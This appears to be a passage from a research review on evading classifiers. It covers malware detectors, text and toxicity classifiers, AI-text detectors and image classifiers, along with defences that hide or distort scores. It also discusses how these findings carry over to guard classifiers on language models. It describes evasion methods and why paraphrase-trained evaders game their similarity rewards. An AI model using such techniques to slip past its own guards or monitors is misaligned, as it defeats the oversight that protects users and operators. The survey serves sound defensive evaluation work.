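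The static engines of three commercial products were harder to evade, with success rates of 32% to 48% on 1,000 files. The bandit beat random choice by 8 to 9 percentage points on two products, but by the end of the test it had almost no lead on the third. Changing a single byte was enough to evade the three products on 33, 32 and 3 files respectively, which suggests that in those cases the product was matching an exact signature rather than using a learned classifier.

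Quertier and colleagues used agents that choose changes one after another, and compared two standard algorithms for training them. DQN estimates how much reward each change will bring and picks the change with the highest estimate. REINFORCE makes whole sequences of changes more or less likely depending on how well they worked. The agents received scores from three research detectors but only a yes or no from a commercial product.

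DQN agents evaded MalConv on 100% of 500 test files, a detector that turns files into grey images on 98%, and EMBER on 67%. REINFORCE did better on EMBER, but the paper gives its rate as 74.2% in the introduction and 80% in the results. Random choice achieved 76%, 90% and 25% on the three detectors, so the agents' high rates on the first two were due in large part to how easy those detectors were to evade. The DQN agent that evaded MalConv every time used only one kind of change, so a fixed rule would have done just as well, as one nearly did in Zhou and colleagues' image experiments.

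DQN evaded the commercial product with 15 of 50 files (30%), random choice with 25 (50%) and REINFORCE with 35 (70%). Quertier and colleagues suggest that DQN did poorly because the product gave no score, so only the last change before a success earned a reward. The agent would then have relied on that change alone, even though earlier ones may have contributed more to the evasion. This explanation is plausible, but the sample was small because the product responded slowly.

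### Why the rates are hard to compare

The main results look like this side by side:

| Study | Detector | Feedback | Test files | Evasion rate | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PDFrate (copy) | Score | 500 | 100% | Not tested |
| | Hidost | Score | 500 | 100% | Not tested |
| Anderson and colleagues | Decision trees | Yes or no | Up to 200 in each of four sets | 10–24% | 9–23% |
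| Song and colleagues | MalConv | Yes or no | 5,000 | 97.7% | Lower |
| | EMBER | Yes or no | 5,000 | 74.4% | Lower |
| | Three commercial engines | Yes or no | 1,000 | 32–48% | Lower on two, about equal on one |
| Quertier and colleagues | MalConv | Score | 500 | 100% | 76% |
| | Grey-image detector | Score | 500 | 98–100% | 90% |
| | EMBER | Score | 500 | 67–80% | 25% |
| | Commercial product | Yes or no | 50 | 30–70% | 50% |

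The table does not rank the attacks or show progress from 2018 to 2022, because the detectors and the malware differ between studies. Even the same detector is easier to evade at a higher threshold. Song and colleagues picked files that more than 80% of VirusTotal's engines already recognised. Quertier and colleagues chose a recent collection because files from some older ones had been quite simple to get past a detector.

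The searches also had different limits, so a low evasion rate may mean only that the search stopped early. Anderson's agent could make ten changes to a file, while Song and colleagues allowed 60 attempts. Xu and colleagues allowed each search up to 20 generations of 48 versions, or about 960 in all, and reran failed searches.

The real evasion rate depends heavily on how many of the altered files still work. Song and colleagues applied single changes from Anderson's toolkit to 50 malicious files and found that only 37% of the results behaved as the originals had, compared with 96% for their own rewritten tools. Anderson's figure of eight in ten came from a tiny sample and a looser test, since a file can run properly and still behave differently. When 24% of files evade a detector, the real evasion rate is 19% if 80% of those files work and 9% if only 37% do.

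There is also the question of what the percentage is a percentage of. These studies count only files that the detector caught before the attack, which is reasonable for measuring an attack but flatters a detector that misses a lot to begin with. If a detector catches a share r of malware and the attack evades it on a share e of those files, the share it misses under attack is

(1 − r) + r × e

If a detector catches 90% of malware and attackers then evade it with 24% of what it caught, as in Anderson's test on mixed malware, it misses about 32% in total. A detector that catches only 60%, and that attackers evade with 10% of those, misses 46% despite its lower evasion rate.

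An attack consists of a set of possible changes and a strategy for choosing among them. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *REPLICANT* that researchers often introduce both at once, so a mediocre strategy can look good because it has better changes to choose from. Song and colleagues had addressed this problem in one experiment. McFadden and colleagues designed their whole study to avoid it, giving every attack the same possible changes and the same information in 379,680 runs on Android malware.

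In one study, an agent practises on a substitute detector whose training data differs from the target's. At each step, it decides whether to change the file again or submit it to the target, which returns only a yes-or-no result. The agent evaded seven detectors 78.8% of the time on average. This was 20.9% to 39.2% higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier attacks, which implies that those succeeded roughly 57% to 65% of the time. Transferring the agent's policy to a new detector had a success rate 82% higher, in relative terms, than transferring the finished files.

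This is much stronger evidence for learning than Anderson's study provided, because a better set of changes can't explain the gap. It is consistent with Song's finding that planning ahead added little on Windows files. In both cases, knowledge of which changes tend to work carries over, and McFadden's agent also learns when a query is worth making. Like Anderson's group, McFadden and colleagues then used the evading files to retrain detectors.

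### Static detectors and whole products

Malware that evades a static detector can still be stopped by other defenses. Song and colleagues ran a small test with 30 altered ransomware files that had passed the static checks of three commercial products. Two of the products stopped all 30 when they ran. The third caught every file when it could query the vendor's servers, but when it was offline, it let all 30 encrypt the machine's files.

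Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) studied this question directly in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. Vendors keep their designs secret, but products seem to check signatures first, then use a static classifier, and run the file in a sandbox only if doubt remains. This order puts the fastest checks first. Checking signatures takes hundredths of a second, a static classifier takes fractions of a second, and running the file often takes several seconds.

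In this arrangement, the static classifier has two thresholds. It blocks files that score above the upper one, allows files that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to the sandbox. If an attacker lowers a file's score only to the middle range, the sandbox still inspects the file, whereas a score below the lower threshold avoids the sandbox. Published evasion rates usually count any file that scores below a single threshold, so they don't distinguish between these outcomes.

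Ponte and colleagues built a system of this kind and found that sending fewer files to the sandbox saved a lot of computing with little loss of accuracy on ordinary files, but made the system easier to evade. Training the later stages only on files that the earlier ones had passed along saved more computing but weakened the system further, since those stages had less data to learn from. Attackers who knew more about the system did better against it. The study's attacks changed only what the signatures and the static classifier see, because the researchers knew of no effective method they could use against the sandbox stage.

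### Files that escaped detection in practice

These studies all made their own evasive files, while *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) includes files that had already evaded antivirus products. The dataset covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats, first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Its "challenge set" contains 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products detected at first. When VirusTotal scanned each file again a month or more later, at least five unrelated products flagged it.

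Joyce and colleagues trained a standard decision-tree classifier on the first 52 weeks of ordinary files and tested it on the last 12. It caught 94.5% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They also measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows what share of the classifier's alarms are real as it catches more of the malware. The classifier scored 0.997 out of a possible 1 on the ordinary test files, and 0.572 when the challenge set replaced the ordinary malware.

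The drop somewhat exaggerates the difference. Half of the ordinary test files were malicious, compared with about 2% in the challenge test, and this measure falls when malware is rarer because a larger share of alarms are false. But rarity can't be the main explanation. Joyce and colleagues also tested the classifier on 2,709 files from malware families that were missing from the training data, and it still scored 0.899 even though malicious files made up less than 1% of that test.

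The classifier also did worse with the challenge set on a measure that doesn't depend on how common malware is. When a malicious file and a harmless one were picked at random, it gave the harmless one the higher score about 0.3% of the time on ordinary files and 4.6% of the time with the challenge set, about fifteen times as often.

Nobody knows how many of the 6,315 files had been altered on purpose to escape detection, and some may just have been new. The set contains only files that all of the roughly 70 existing products missed, so it can't show how often attackers succeed. But a newly trained classifier also had trouble with them, which shows that different detectors miss many of the same files.

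## What have studies of text classifiers found?

Text classifiers label writing such as emails, comments and news articles, and the guards on language models are text classifiers too. Malware researchers can run an altered file to see whether it still works, but no such test can show whether an altered sentence has kept its meaning. People or programs have to judge that, and attack success rates in this field depend heavily on how strict they are.

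### What counts as the same meaning?

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that two different texts are never indistinguishable, so text has no equivalent of the invisible changes that fool image classifiers. Counting the changed words isn't a reliable way to tell whether a sentence has kept its meaning either, since a single "not" can reverse it.

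Researchers therefore usually let a program decide. If F is the classifier's decision, x⁰ the original text and x the altered one, an evasion counts as successful when

F(x) ≠ F(x⁰) and Sim(x, x⁰) ≥ ε

Sim is a measure of similarity, and ε is the lowest value the researchers accept. A common method turns each text into a long list of numbers and compares the lists, which are similar for texts with related meanings. This is at best a rough guide, because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, and a program that learns from context can easily treat them as similar.

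Morris and colleagues list four things that an attacker may need to preserve: the meaning, the grammar, most of the original characters, and the impression that nobody has tampered with the text. Which ones matter depends on the situation. A plagiarised essay, for example, has to be grammatical. People who download an illegally shared PDF may know that someone altered it to get past a filter, but they don't mind as long as the content is intact.

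### Spam and toxic comments

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) traces the study of attacks on text classifiers back to spam filters. The early spam studies penalized the attacker for each change, but did not establish whether the altered emails would still have sold anything.

A later target was Perspective, a service from Google and its offshoot Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. Its developers trained it on millions of comments rated by panels of ten people. The New York Times planned to use it to flag abusive comments for its moderators.

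Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took nine abusive phrases from Perspective's demonstration page and altered the spelling of the abusive words by hand. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%, though a reader would still recognise the insults. Random misspellings had less effect than these deliberate ones, just as random noise affects image classifiers less than adversarial changes do.

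They also negated the nine phrases, and although most of them were no longer insulting, they still scored between 65% and 84%. Every altered insult scored lower than every negated phrase, so no threshold could have blocked the altered insults without also blocking the negated phrases.

The 2017 study used nine hand-picked phrases, so it can't show how common such errors are. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) found that Perspective had not significantly improved since then. The service will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

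### Replacing words automatically

A spelling checker can catch many altered spellings, so researchers turned to replacing words with synonyms. The best-known program of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It sees the classifier's score and replaces words until the decision changes. One of its targets was BERT, a language model that was then among the best for classifying text. These are the results for BERT on 1,000 texts of each kind:

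| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Full film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News items, by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

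Only the fake news classifier, in the last row, resembles a content moderation system, since negative film reviews are not prohibited content. It kept the most accuracy under attack, and fooling it took by far the most queries.

TextFooler accepted a replacement word if it was the same part of speech and if both the word and the whole sentence stayed similar enough to the original. On the sentence similarity measure, where identical texts score 1, the altered news items averaged only 0.57. Jin and colleagues had people judge samples of the altered texts and concluded that the changes had preserved meaning and grammar.

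### How many of the successes were real?

Morris and colleagues doubted this. They suspected that people call two texts "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and set the threshold at 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier program based on evolutionary search averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found that the changes had added errors to 38% of the texts. People shown a mixture of real and altered sentences correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

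TextFooler changed a film review's phrase "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's classification changed from positive to negative. The new classification was arguably correct, since "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's checks until people agreed, on average, that the altered text kept its meaning. The attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. Nearly all of the drop came from the similarity checks. Removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two percentage points, while removing the strict similarity check on individual words raised it to 53–87%. Most of the original successes had relied on words that weren't close synonyms.

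The looser checks had also distorted comparisons between programs. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than those of the evolutionary search, but when the same checks were applied to both, the evolutionary search had a slightly higher success rate (12.0%) than TextFooler (10.6%). However, it needed about 4,400 queries per text, while TextFooler needed 27. Comparisons between attacks on malware detectors had a similar problem.

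This criticism of the published rates is convincing, but it doesn't show that the classifiers were safe. Strict similarity checks also reject some good rewrites, because a faithful paraphrase may share few words with the original. Morris and colleagues tested only synonym replacement under these checks, and did not determine how accurately BERT would classify paraphrases that keep the meaning.

### Rewriting with language models

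Language models have since made such paraphrases easy to produce. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used these paraphrases against classifiers of propaganda, false claims, rumours and one-sided news. They allowed 50 queries per text, since social media sites appear to let users post between 10 and 100 times a day. Their more careful method changed BERT's decision on 39% of propaganda texts and 44% of claims, but only 14% of rumour threads and 19% of news articles. The rates for an older word-replacement program were 35%, 31%, 5% and 0%, respectively.

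Two linguists compared the results without knowing which method had produced which text. When they had a preference, they judged the new method better at preserving meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This comparison doesn't show how many of the new method's texts kept their meaning. The linguists agreed with each other only 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. The language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that were too different from the original to be useful.

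In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked whole fact-checking systems, which look up evidence before they judge a claim. The systems returned only "true" or "false", and the researchers could query them up to ten times for each of 500 political statements. The attacks succeeded 20% to 40% of the time against three modern systems and 97% of the time against an old one that matched keywords. Most of this success came from simply having a language model rewrite the claim. Letting the model learn from failed attempts added 4 to 10 percentage points on the modern systems.

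Every rewrite had to pass two similarity measures and a check by a language model. To set the cut-offs for the similarity measures, Bethany and colleagues had three people judge 200 pairs of claims. The judges' agreement was 1.0 on whether the texts were coherent but 0.61 on whether they meant the same, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. When people disagree this much about meaning, no automatic check can match human judgement exactly.

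A simple defence, having another language model first put each claim into plain language, reduced the attacks' success against the modern systems by 48% to 65% in relative terms. Bethany and colleagues leave a fuller evaluation of defences to future work.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer a question about a text with a probability or a choice. Its review checked whether each altered text still had the same correct answer, rather than the same meaning. This check suits classifiers better, because a text can lose some of its meaning and still belong to the same class. The review kept 5,586 of 7,802 altered inputs. Without it, one method would have had a success rate of 38.4% instead of 8.3%. But the reviewers were language models, so the result still depends on a model's judgement.

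On the main model tested, synonyms changed 9.1% of correct decisions and paraphrases changed 8.0%, about what Morris and colleagues had found under strict checks. Several methods that added new text to influence the decision did much better and raised the overall rate to 46.3%. A classifier's resistance to rewording is therefore weak evidence that it will resist other kinds of change.

### Learning from earlier texts

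All of these programs start from scratch with each new text. In *Know Thine Enemy*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used reinforcement learning to build an agent that trains on a classifier first, then applies what it has learned to new texts. Against a BERT fact-checking classifier, it succeeded 99.5% of the time and needed 7 queries on average, while a standard word-replacement program succeeded 77% of the time and needed 147. Without the earlier training, the same agent needed 74.

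Training the agent also took queries. The agent went through 3,200 texts twenty times, making at least five queries per text each time, for a total of at least 320,000. Because it then used about 139 fewer queries per text than the word-replacement program, it would have to attack about 2,300 texts to offset those 320,000 queries.

The agent did worse on long texts. It changed BERT's decision on 58% of news articles, compared with 97% for the word-replacement program. The researchers also read 67 of its successes on propaganda and found many ungrammatical sentences, invented words and missing phrases. This isn't surprising, because the agent was rewarded for changing the classifier's score and decision, and nothing in the reward measured meaning.

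### Detectors of AI-written text

Some schools and publishers use detectors of AI-written text, and other researchers have trained language models to get past them. *How Reliable Are AI-Generated-Text Detectors?* (2023) was an early study that used a detector's output as the reward, and *AuthorMist* (2025) used the same idea to train a paraphrasing model.

Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, trained a paraphrasing model to evade two detectors and tested it on four, with each detector set to flag 1% of human-written texts. On average, the detectors caught 45% of unaltered AI-written texts, 28% after an ordinary paraphrase, and 2.4% after a paraphrase by the trained model. The strongest detector was not used in training, but its detection rate still fell from 84% to 9%. The other three caught only 20% to 39% of the texts even before paraphrasing.

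The trained model's paraphrases had lost much of the original meaning. Ranganath and Ramesh used a program that estimates whether two texts imply each other. It gave ordinary paraphrases an average score of 0.97 and the trained model's paraphrases 0.32. The similarity measure used in training fell only from 0.97 to 0.90, so the model had learned to score well on it without preserving the meaning it was intended to measure.

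The way the reward combined the two goals made this worse. If x is the original text, y the rewritten one, s(y) the detector's score between 0 and 1, and m(x, y) the similarity, the usual reward is

(1 − s(y)) + β × m(x, y)

where β sets how much similarity counts. Suppose that β is 0.2. A rewrite that lowers the detector's score by 0.5 and the similarity by 0.5 then gains 0.5 and loses only 0.1, so training favors it. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, made similarity a requirement instead:

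maximise the average of 1 − s(y), subject to the average of m(x, y) ≥ τ

Training increases the weight on similarity whenever average similarity drops below a threshold τ, so better evasion can't make up for low similarity. The model evaded the detector used in its training 72.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% for a model trained only to evade and 3% for ordinary paraphrasing.

By this measure, most of the evasion survived. But the requirement applies to the average, so individual texts can fall short, and the measure may be too lenient. Wang and colleagues required an average of 0.85 on a measure that compares texts word by word. Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphrases scored 0.87 on a version of the same measure, despite doing so badly on the test of whether the texts implied each other. The two groups may have calculated it differently, but a score of 0.85 is weak evidence that a text has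 kept its meaning.

A model trained to evade a detector can also succeed without writing more like a person. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) reports that training raised a model's evasion rate against a stand-in detector from 1.5% to 98.5%, and links high evasion rates to simpler language rather than to more elaborate, human-like writing.

### What carries over to guard classifiers

A classifier that guards a language model has to recognise forbidden content in wordings it has never seen. A larger classifier isn't necessarily better at this. In *Know Thine Enemy*, a classifier built on the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma was easier to attack than the much smaller BERT.

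The studies of AI-text detectors are a poor guide to how often attacks on guards succeed. These detectors rely on signs that AI wrote a text, which an attacker can remove while keeping the content. A guard detects harmful content, which remains in a faithful paraphrase. Misinformation classifiers are a closer comparison because they also classify content, and under tight query limits they were much more robust to attack than the AI-text detectors.

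Most of these experiments used single texts, often only a sentence or two long, whereas a guard may judge a long conversation. Attacks on misinformation classifiers were usually less successful on long texts, but the searches also had too few queries or too little practice, so the results don't show that long texts are harder to disguise. A guard that checks an answer as the model writes it also gets repeated chances to stop it.

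Guards differ most from other text classifiers in what an attacker has to preserve. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a language model doesn't need natural or even grammatical text, so they have more freedom than a spammer, who has to persuade a stranger. But the language model must still understand the request, and the answer must get past the guard and be correct enough to use. One wrong quantity can ruin a set of instructions, whereas a student can still hand in an essay that is missing a few arguments. Comparing two wordings for similarity doesn't show whether an answer is still correct enough to use, so tests of guards have to grade the answers themselves.

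## What changes when the classifier returns only a yes or no?

Suppose a classifier blocks every input that scores above 0.5, and a forbidden input scores 0.93. An attacker tries three altered versions, which score 0.91, 0.93 and 0.88. If the attacker can see these scores, the search can continue from the third version, which lowered the score most. If only the decisions are visible, the attacker sees "blocked" three times and has no reason to prefer any of the versions.

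Hiding the score is therefore an obvious defence, and it is easy to implement because the operator changes only what the classifier reports. It has never been a complete defence, however. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer evaded filters using only their yes-or-no decisions, though it typically needed thousands of queries. Decision-only attacks on image classifiers have since come to need far fewer queries, and malware researchers have disagreed about how much the score helps an attacker.

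### How much a decision reveals

A yes or no can carry at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it can carry almost seven bits. A sevenfold difference alone would not slow an attacker much, but the gap is usually much wider because an answer the attacker can predict carries almost no information. If only one altered version in 1,000 passes, each yes or no carries about 0.01 bits on average.

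A decision-based search therefore learns most from inputs close to the threshold, where either answer is likely. With images, such inputs are easy to find. Take a picture that the classifier blocks and another that it passes, and blend one gradually into the other. Somewhere along the way the decision changes. A query at the halfway point shows which half contains the change, and ten such queries locate it to within a thousandth of the distance. If x⁰ is the original image and v a direction in which to alter it, the search can measure

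g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the classifier passes x⁰ + r·v

and then look for directions that make g(v) smaller. This distance does the work of a score, except that each reading takes several queries instead of one. Most decision-based searches on images follow this plan, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. It doesn't transfer neatly to text or programs, since there is usually no working file halfway between two others.

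Scores also make it easier to copy a classifier. In the invented spam filter from earlier, a message containing only the word "winner" scores 3, which is that word's weight, so one query per word would reveal the whole filter. A yes or no reveals only whether the total is above the threshold.

Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proved a more general version for classifiers that compute weighted sums of publicly known features. If there are p features and the attacker sees the full set of scores, p well-chosen queries are enough to recover all the weights. In an experiment on a classifier that distinguishes real photos from AI-generated ones, 2,048 queries produced an almost perfect copy. Attacks prepared on the copy came within 0.003 of a white-box attacker's score.

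Yao also proved a limit on what an attacker can learn from short answers. Suppose that the classifier depends on a secret, that no single attempt would succeed against more than a share ρ of the possible secrets, and that each query returns one of M possible answers. After q queries, the attacker's chance of success is at most

M^q × ρ

If ρ is one in a million, an attacker who makes ten yes-or-no queries has at most a 0.1% chance of success. This limit doubles with every query, so after twenty queries it no longer guarantees anything. If the classifier returns a two-decimal score instead, the guarantee disappears after three queries. The result also requires that the attack's success depend on the secret. If one alteration works against most of the possible classifiers, ρ is large from the start and short answers offer no protection.

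### The price on image classifiers

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective decision-based search for complex images and classifiers in general. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves toward the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that makes the classifier right again. The final alterations were about as small as those found by gradient-based attacks. But Debenedetti and colleagues point out that the search needed over 100,000 queries to find them reliably. Later methods have cut this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

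The number of queries depends heavily on how small the alteration has to be. Debenedetti and colleagues compared several methods on ImageNet photos. With a looser limit on the total change, the Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,555 queries and a later method, HopSkipJump, needed 1,752. When they instead limited the change to each pixel value, HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries and RayS, which considers a much smaller set of alterations, needed 328.

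The most recent figures are lower still. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested their method on 200 ImageNet photos. Each pixel value could change by up to 5% of its range, and any wrong answer counted as a success:

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | Best earlier method | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
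| 100 | 15.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 99.0% | 100% |

The HopSkipJump column is puzzling because Debenedetti and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on half of their photos after 3,591 queries, against the same type of network and under a tighter limit. Liu and colleagues' lead over older methods may therefore come partly from how they ran those methods. Still, their own successful attacks took 180 queries on average under the 3,000-query limit. Square Attack, which uses the classifier's scores, averaged 221 in Krone and colleagues' tests on an ImageNet network of the same general kind. The two tests differ in too many ways to rank the methods, but hiding the score no longer multiplies the number of queries by hundreds.

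Some classifiers still take many more queries to fool. Liu and colleagues fooled a large model that matches images to descriptions on 50% of photos within 100 queries and 78.5% within 1,000, but reached 100% only with a limit of 40,000. Their method typically needed only 10 to 20 queries against four commercial services that label ordinary photos.

Evasion is also harder when the attacker needs the classifier to give a particular wrong answer. With 5,000 queries per image, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, fooled an ImageNet classifier 93.9% of the time when any wrong class counted. When they needed one particular class, the rate was 40.2%, even though this test allowed changes more than six times as large. The success rate of RayS, another attack, fell from 93.4% to zero. The attacker in these harder tests had one example image of the desired class. With 30 examples, Yuan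 and colleagues' rate rose to 77.4%.

A content classifier falls somewhere between these cases. It has only two classes, so an evading input has to be classified as "harmless". ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, and mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as a success. The very low query counts therefore probably make evading a content classifier look easier than it is. But "harmless" covers almost everything, so it is a much bigger target than one class in 1,000.

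An attacker can also make up for poor feedback with prior knowledge. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based searches and found that both score-based and decision-based methods had improved. The best method in each group used a substitute model to guess which directions were promising, then used its queries to correct those guesses.

### The dispute over PDF malware

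Xu and colleagues evaded the detectors PDFrate and Hidost with an evolutionary search that used their scores. They suggested hiding the scores as a defence, since the search would be much harder, and perhaps infeasible, without accurate feedback. They also warned that this might not help much against someone who could guess what kinds of features a detector used, because the features would be as fragile as before.

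A year later, Dang, Huang and Chang tested the suggestion in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, presenting it as a simpler claim than Xu's group had made, that hiding the score would be enough to stop the attack. Their attacker had a detector that only accepted or rejected files, a sandbox that showed whether a file still did harm, and a tool that made random changes. Their search method, EvadeHC, counts how many random changes it takes for a file to stop doing harm and how many to get past the detector, then uses the difference as a score.

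EvadeHC evaded both detectors on all 500 of Xu's test files, but an unguided random search did too, so the 100% success rate mostly reflects how weak the detectors were. Guidance made the search faster, cutting the average time per file against Hidost from 6.7 hours to five minutes.

To make the test harder, Dang and colleagues lowered the detectors' thresholds, so that they blocked more files, and allowed only 2,500 detector queries per file. They also ran Xu's method, which still received scores, and a more economical random search as a baseline:

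| Detector | Threshold | EvadeHC (decisions) | Xu's method (scores) | Random search (decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate | 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| PDFrate | 0.35 | 35% | 26% | 5% |
| Hidost | −0.75 | 62% | 50% | 8% |

Surprisingly, EvadeHC did better than Xu's method despite getting less information from the detector. Dang and colleagues suspect this is because EvadeHC constructs its own score from both the detector's and the sandbox's results, whereas Xu's method is guided mainly by the detector's score. That score can steadily improve while a file gets closer to breaking, and it doesn't reflect the approaching failure. They add that if a detector can be fooled, its score can't be a reliable measure of how malicious a file is.

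This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They also switched off a feature of Xu's method that reused successful sequences of changes on later files. This was fair in one sense, since EvadeHC had no such memory, but it removed part of what had made Xu's method efficient. The experiment compares two complete searches, so it can't show what either would gain or lose from different feedback. An attacker with the score could use it and also count changes as EvadeHC does.

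Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. Hiding the score would have disabled Xu's search as written, but it did not protect the detectors. Lowering the threshold helped far more. On PDFrate, moving it from 0.45 to 0.35 cut EvadeHC's success from 100% to 35% under the same query limit. PDFrate's designers had reported that any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 gave almost the same accuracy on ordinary files, because most files scored close to 0 or 1, so a stricter threshold would wrongly flag few additional files. Few classifiers separate their inputs so cleanly, however, and a longer search might still find evading versions of files for which 2,500 queries were not enough.

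### Defences that alter the score

An operator who doesn't want to hide the score completely can make it less useful to an attacker, most simply by rounding it. Rounded to one decimal place, all four scores in the opening example become 0.9, so the attacker can no longer rank them. Rounding hinders searches that advance by small steps, since most steps no longer change the reported score. An attacker who takes bigger steps, or makes several changes before comparing scores, can still see progress. Rounding also protects only weakly against copying. Yao proved that small errors in the reported scores lead to proportionally small errors in the copy, as long as the attacker's queries are varied enough and no probability is too close to zero. Honest users lose only fine distinctions between scores, which they may not need.

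Adding random noise to the scores has a different weakness, which is that an attacker can average it out. If each reported score is off by about 0.1 in a random direction, the attacker can no longer tell a version that scores 0.91 from one that scores 0.93 by querying each once. But averaging about 200 readings of each version would usually show which is lower. If the same input always gets the same wrong score, repeating the query doesn't help, though the attacker can still average over many slightly different inputs.

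Some defences add the noise to the input instead. This can also disrupt a decision-based search, because inputs near the threshold may pass on one query and fail on the next. But it makes the classifier less accurate for everyone. In Fu and colleagues' tests, one such defence caused image classifiers to misclassify between 1.4% and 4.3% of the ordinary photos they had previously classified correctly.

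A third approach leaves every decision unchanged but systematically distorts the score. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, distorts the margin that a score-based search on images tries to push below zero. The simplest version divides the possible margins into intervals, for example from 0 to 6, and reverses the order within each. If an attacker lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, so the attacker discards a change that was progress.

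AAA works very well against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but an attacker who does can look for changes that make the reported margin worse. A later version reversed the order only in some stretches, but Fu and colleagues got around that too by changing direction whenever the search stalled.

Their own proposal, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), cuts each interval into many narrow strips. In alternate strips the reported margin falls as the true one falls, and in the others it rises. With their settings, a true margin of 5 is reported as either 5.3 or 0.3, depending on the strip, and a true margin of 4 as 4.6 or 0.6. A search that reaches the 0.3 gets stuck, because every smaller true margin in the interval looks worse. Reversing the search direction leads to a similar trap.

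Fu and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 photos that the classifiers had originally got right. They used Square Attack with up to 2,500 queries, in its standard form and with three modifications meant to get around the defences. These are the results for one network:

| Defence | Correct without attack | Correct under standard attack | Correct under the most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|
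| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Noise on the input | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, simple version | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, later version | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| DLD | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

DLD held up best, but the 60.9% at the end of the table reflects the weakness of the search used against it at least as much as the strength of the defence. The modification that did the most damage to DLD sometimes accepts a worse-looking image to escape a trap. Even against the undefended network, it left 58.1% of the photos correctly classified. A better modification might do more damage.

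Fu and colleagues also proved that the standard search has very little chance of beating a randomised version of DLD, even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that each step changes the margin only slightly and that the original image starts at least a full interval away from an error. In the experiment, the standard search still fooled the randomised version on about 30% of the photos, so these assumptions must often have failed.

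Fu and colleagues state the bigger limitation themselves, which is that DLD never changes a decision and so neither helps nor harms against a search that uses only decisions. Liu and colleagues' search uses only decisions, and it fooled an undefended network of a related design on 97.5% of photos within 1,000 queries, under the same limit on the change to each pixel value. If the two networks are about equally easy to fool, an attacker facing DLD would do better to ignore the scores.

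Distorted scores are harder for honest users to ignore. The usual formula for turning a margin into a probability gives 99% for a margin of 5 between two classes and 57% for a margin of 0.3, so under DLD a user could see a near-certain answer reported as little better than a guess. That hardly matters to someone who wants only the label, but it matters a great deal to a moderator who reads the least certain cases first or a business that sets its own threshold. Wider intervals give more protection but distort the scores more, so the operator has to decide how much distortion to accept.

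### Why obscured feedback misleads defenders

Hiding or distorting the feedback makes inputs that evade the classifier harder to find but does not remove them. A test that relies on the feedback to search for these inputs will then fail to find them, and the classifier will look much safer than it is. Fu and colleagues compare AAA's history to that of earlier defences that disrupted the gradient, which did well in their designers' tests but failed soon afterwards, when other researchers adapted their attacks. The image classifiers trained with reinforcement learning, described earlier, looked safer than they were for a similar reason.

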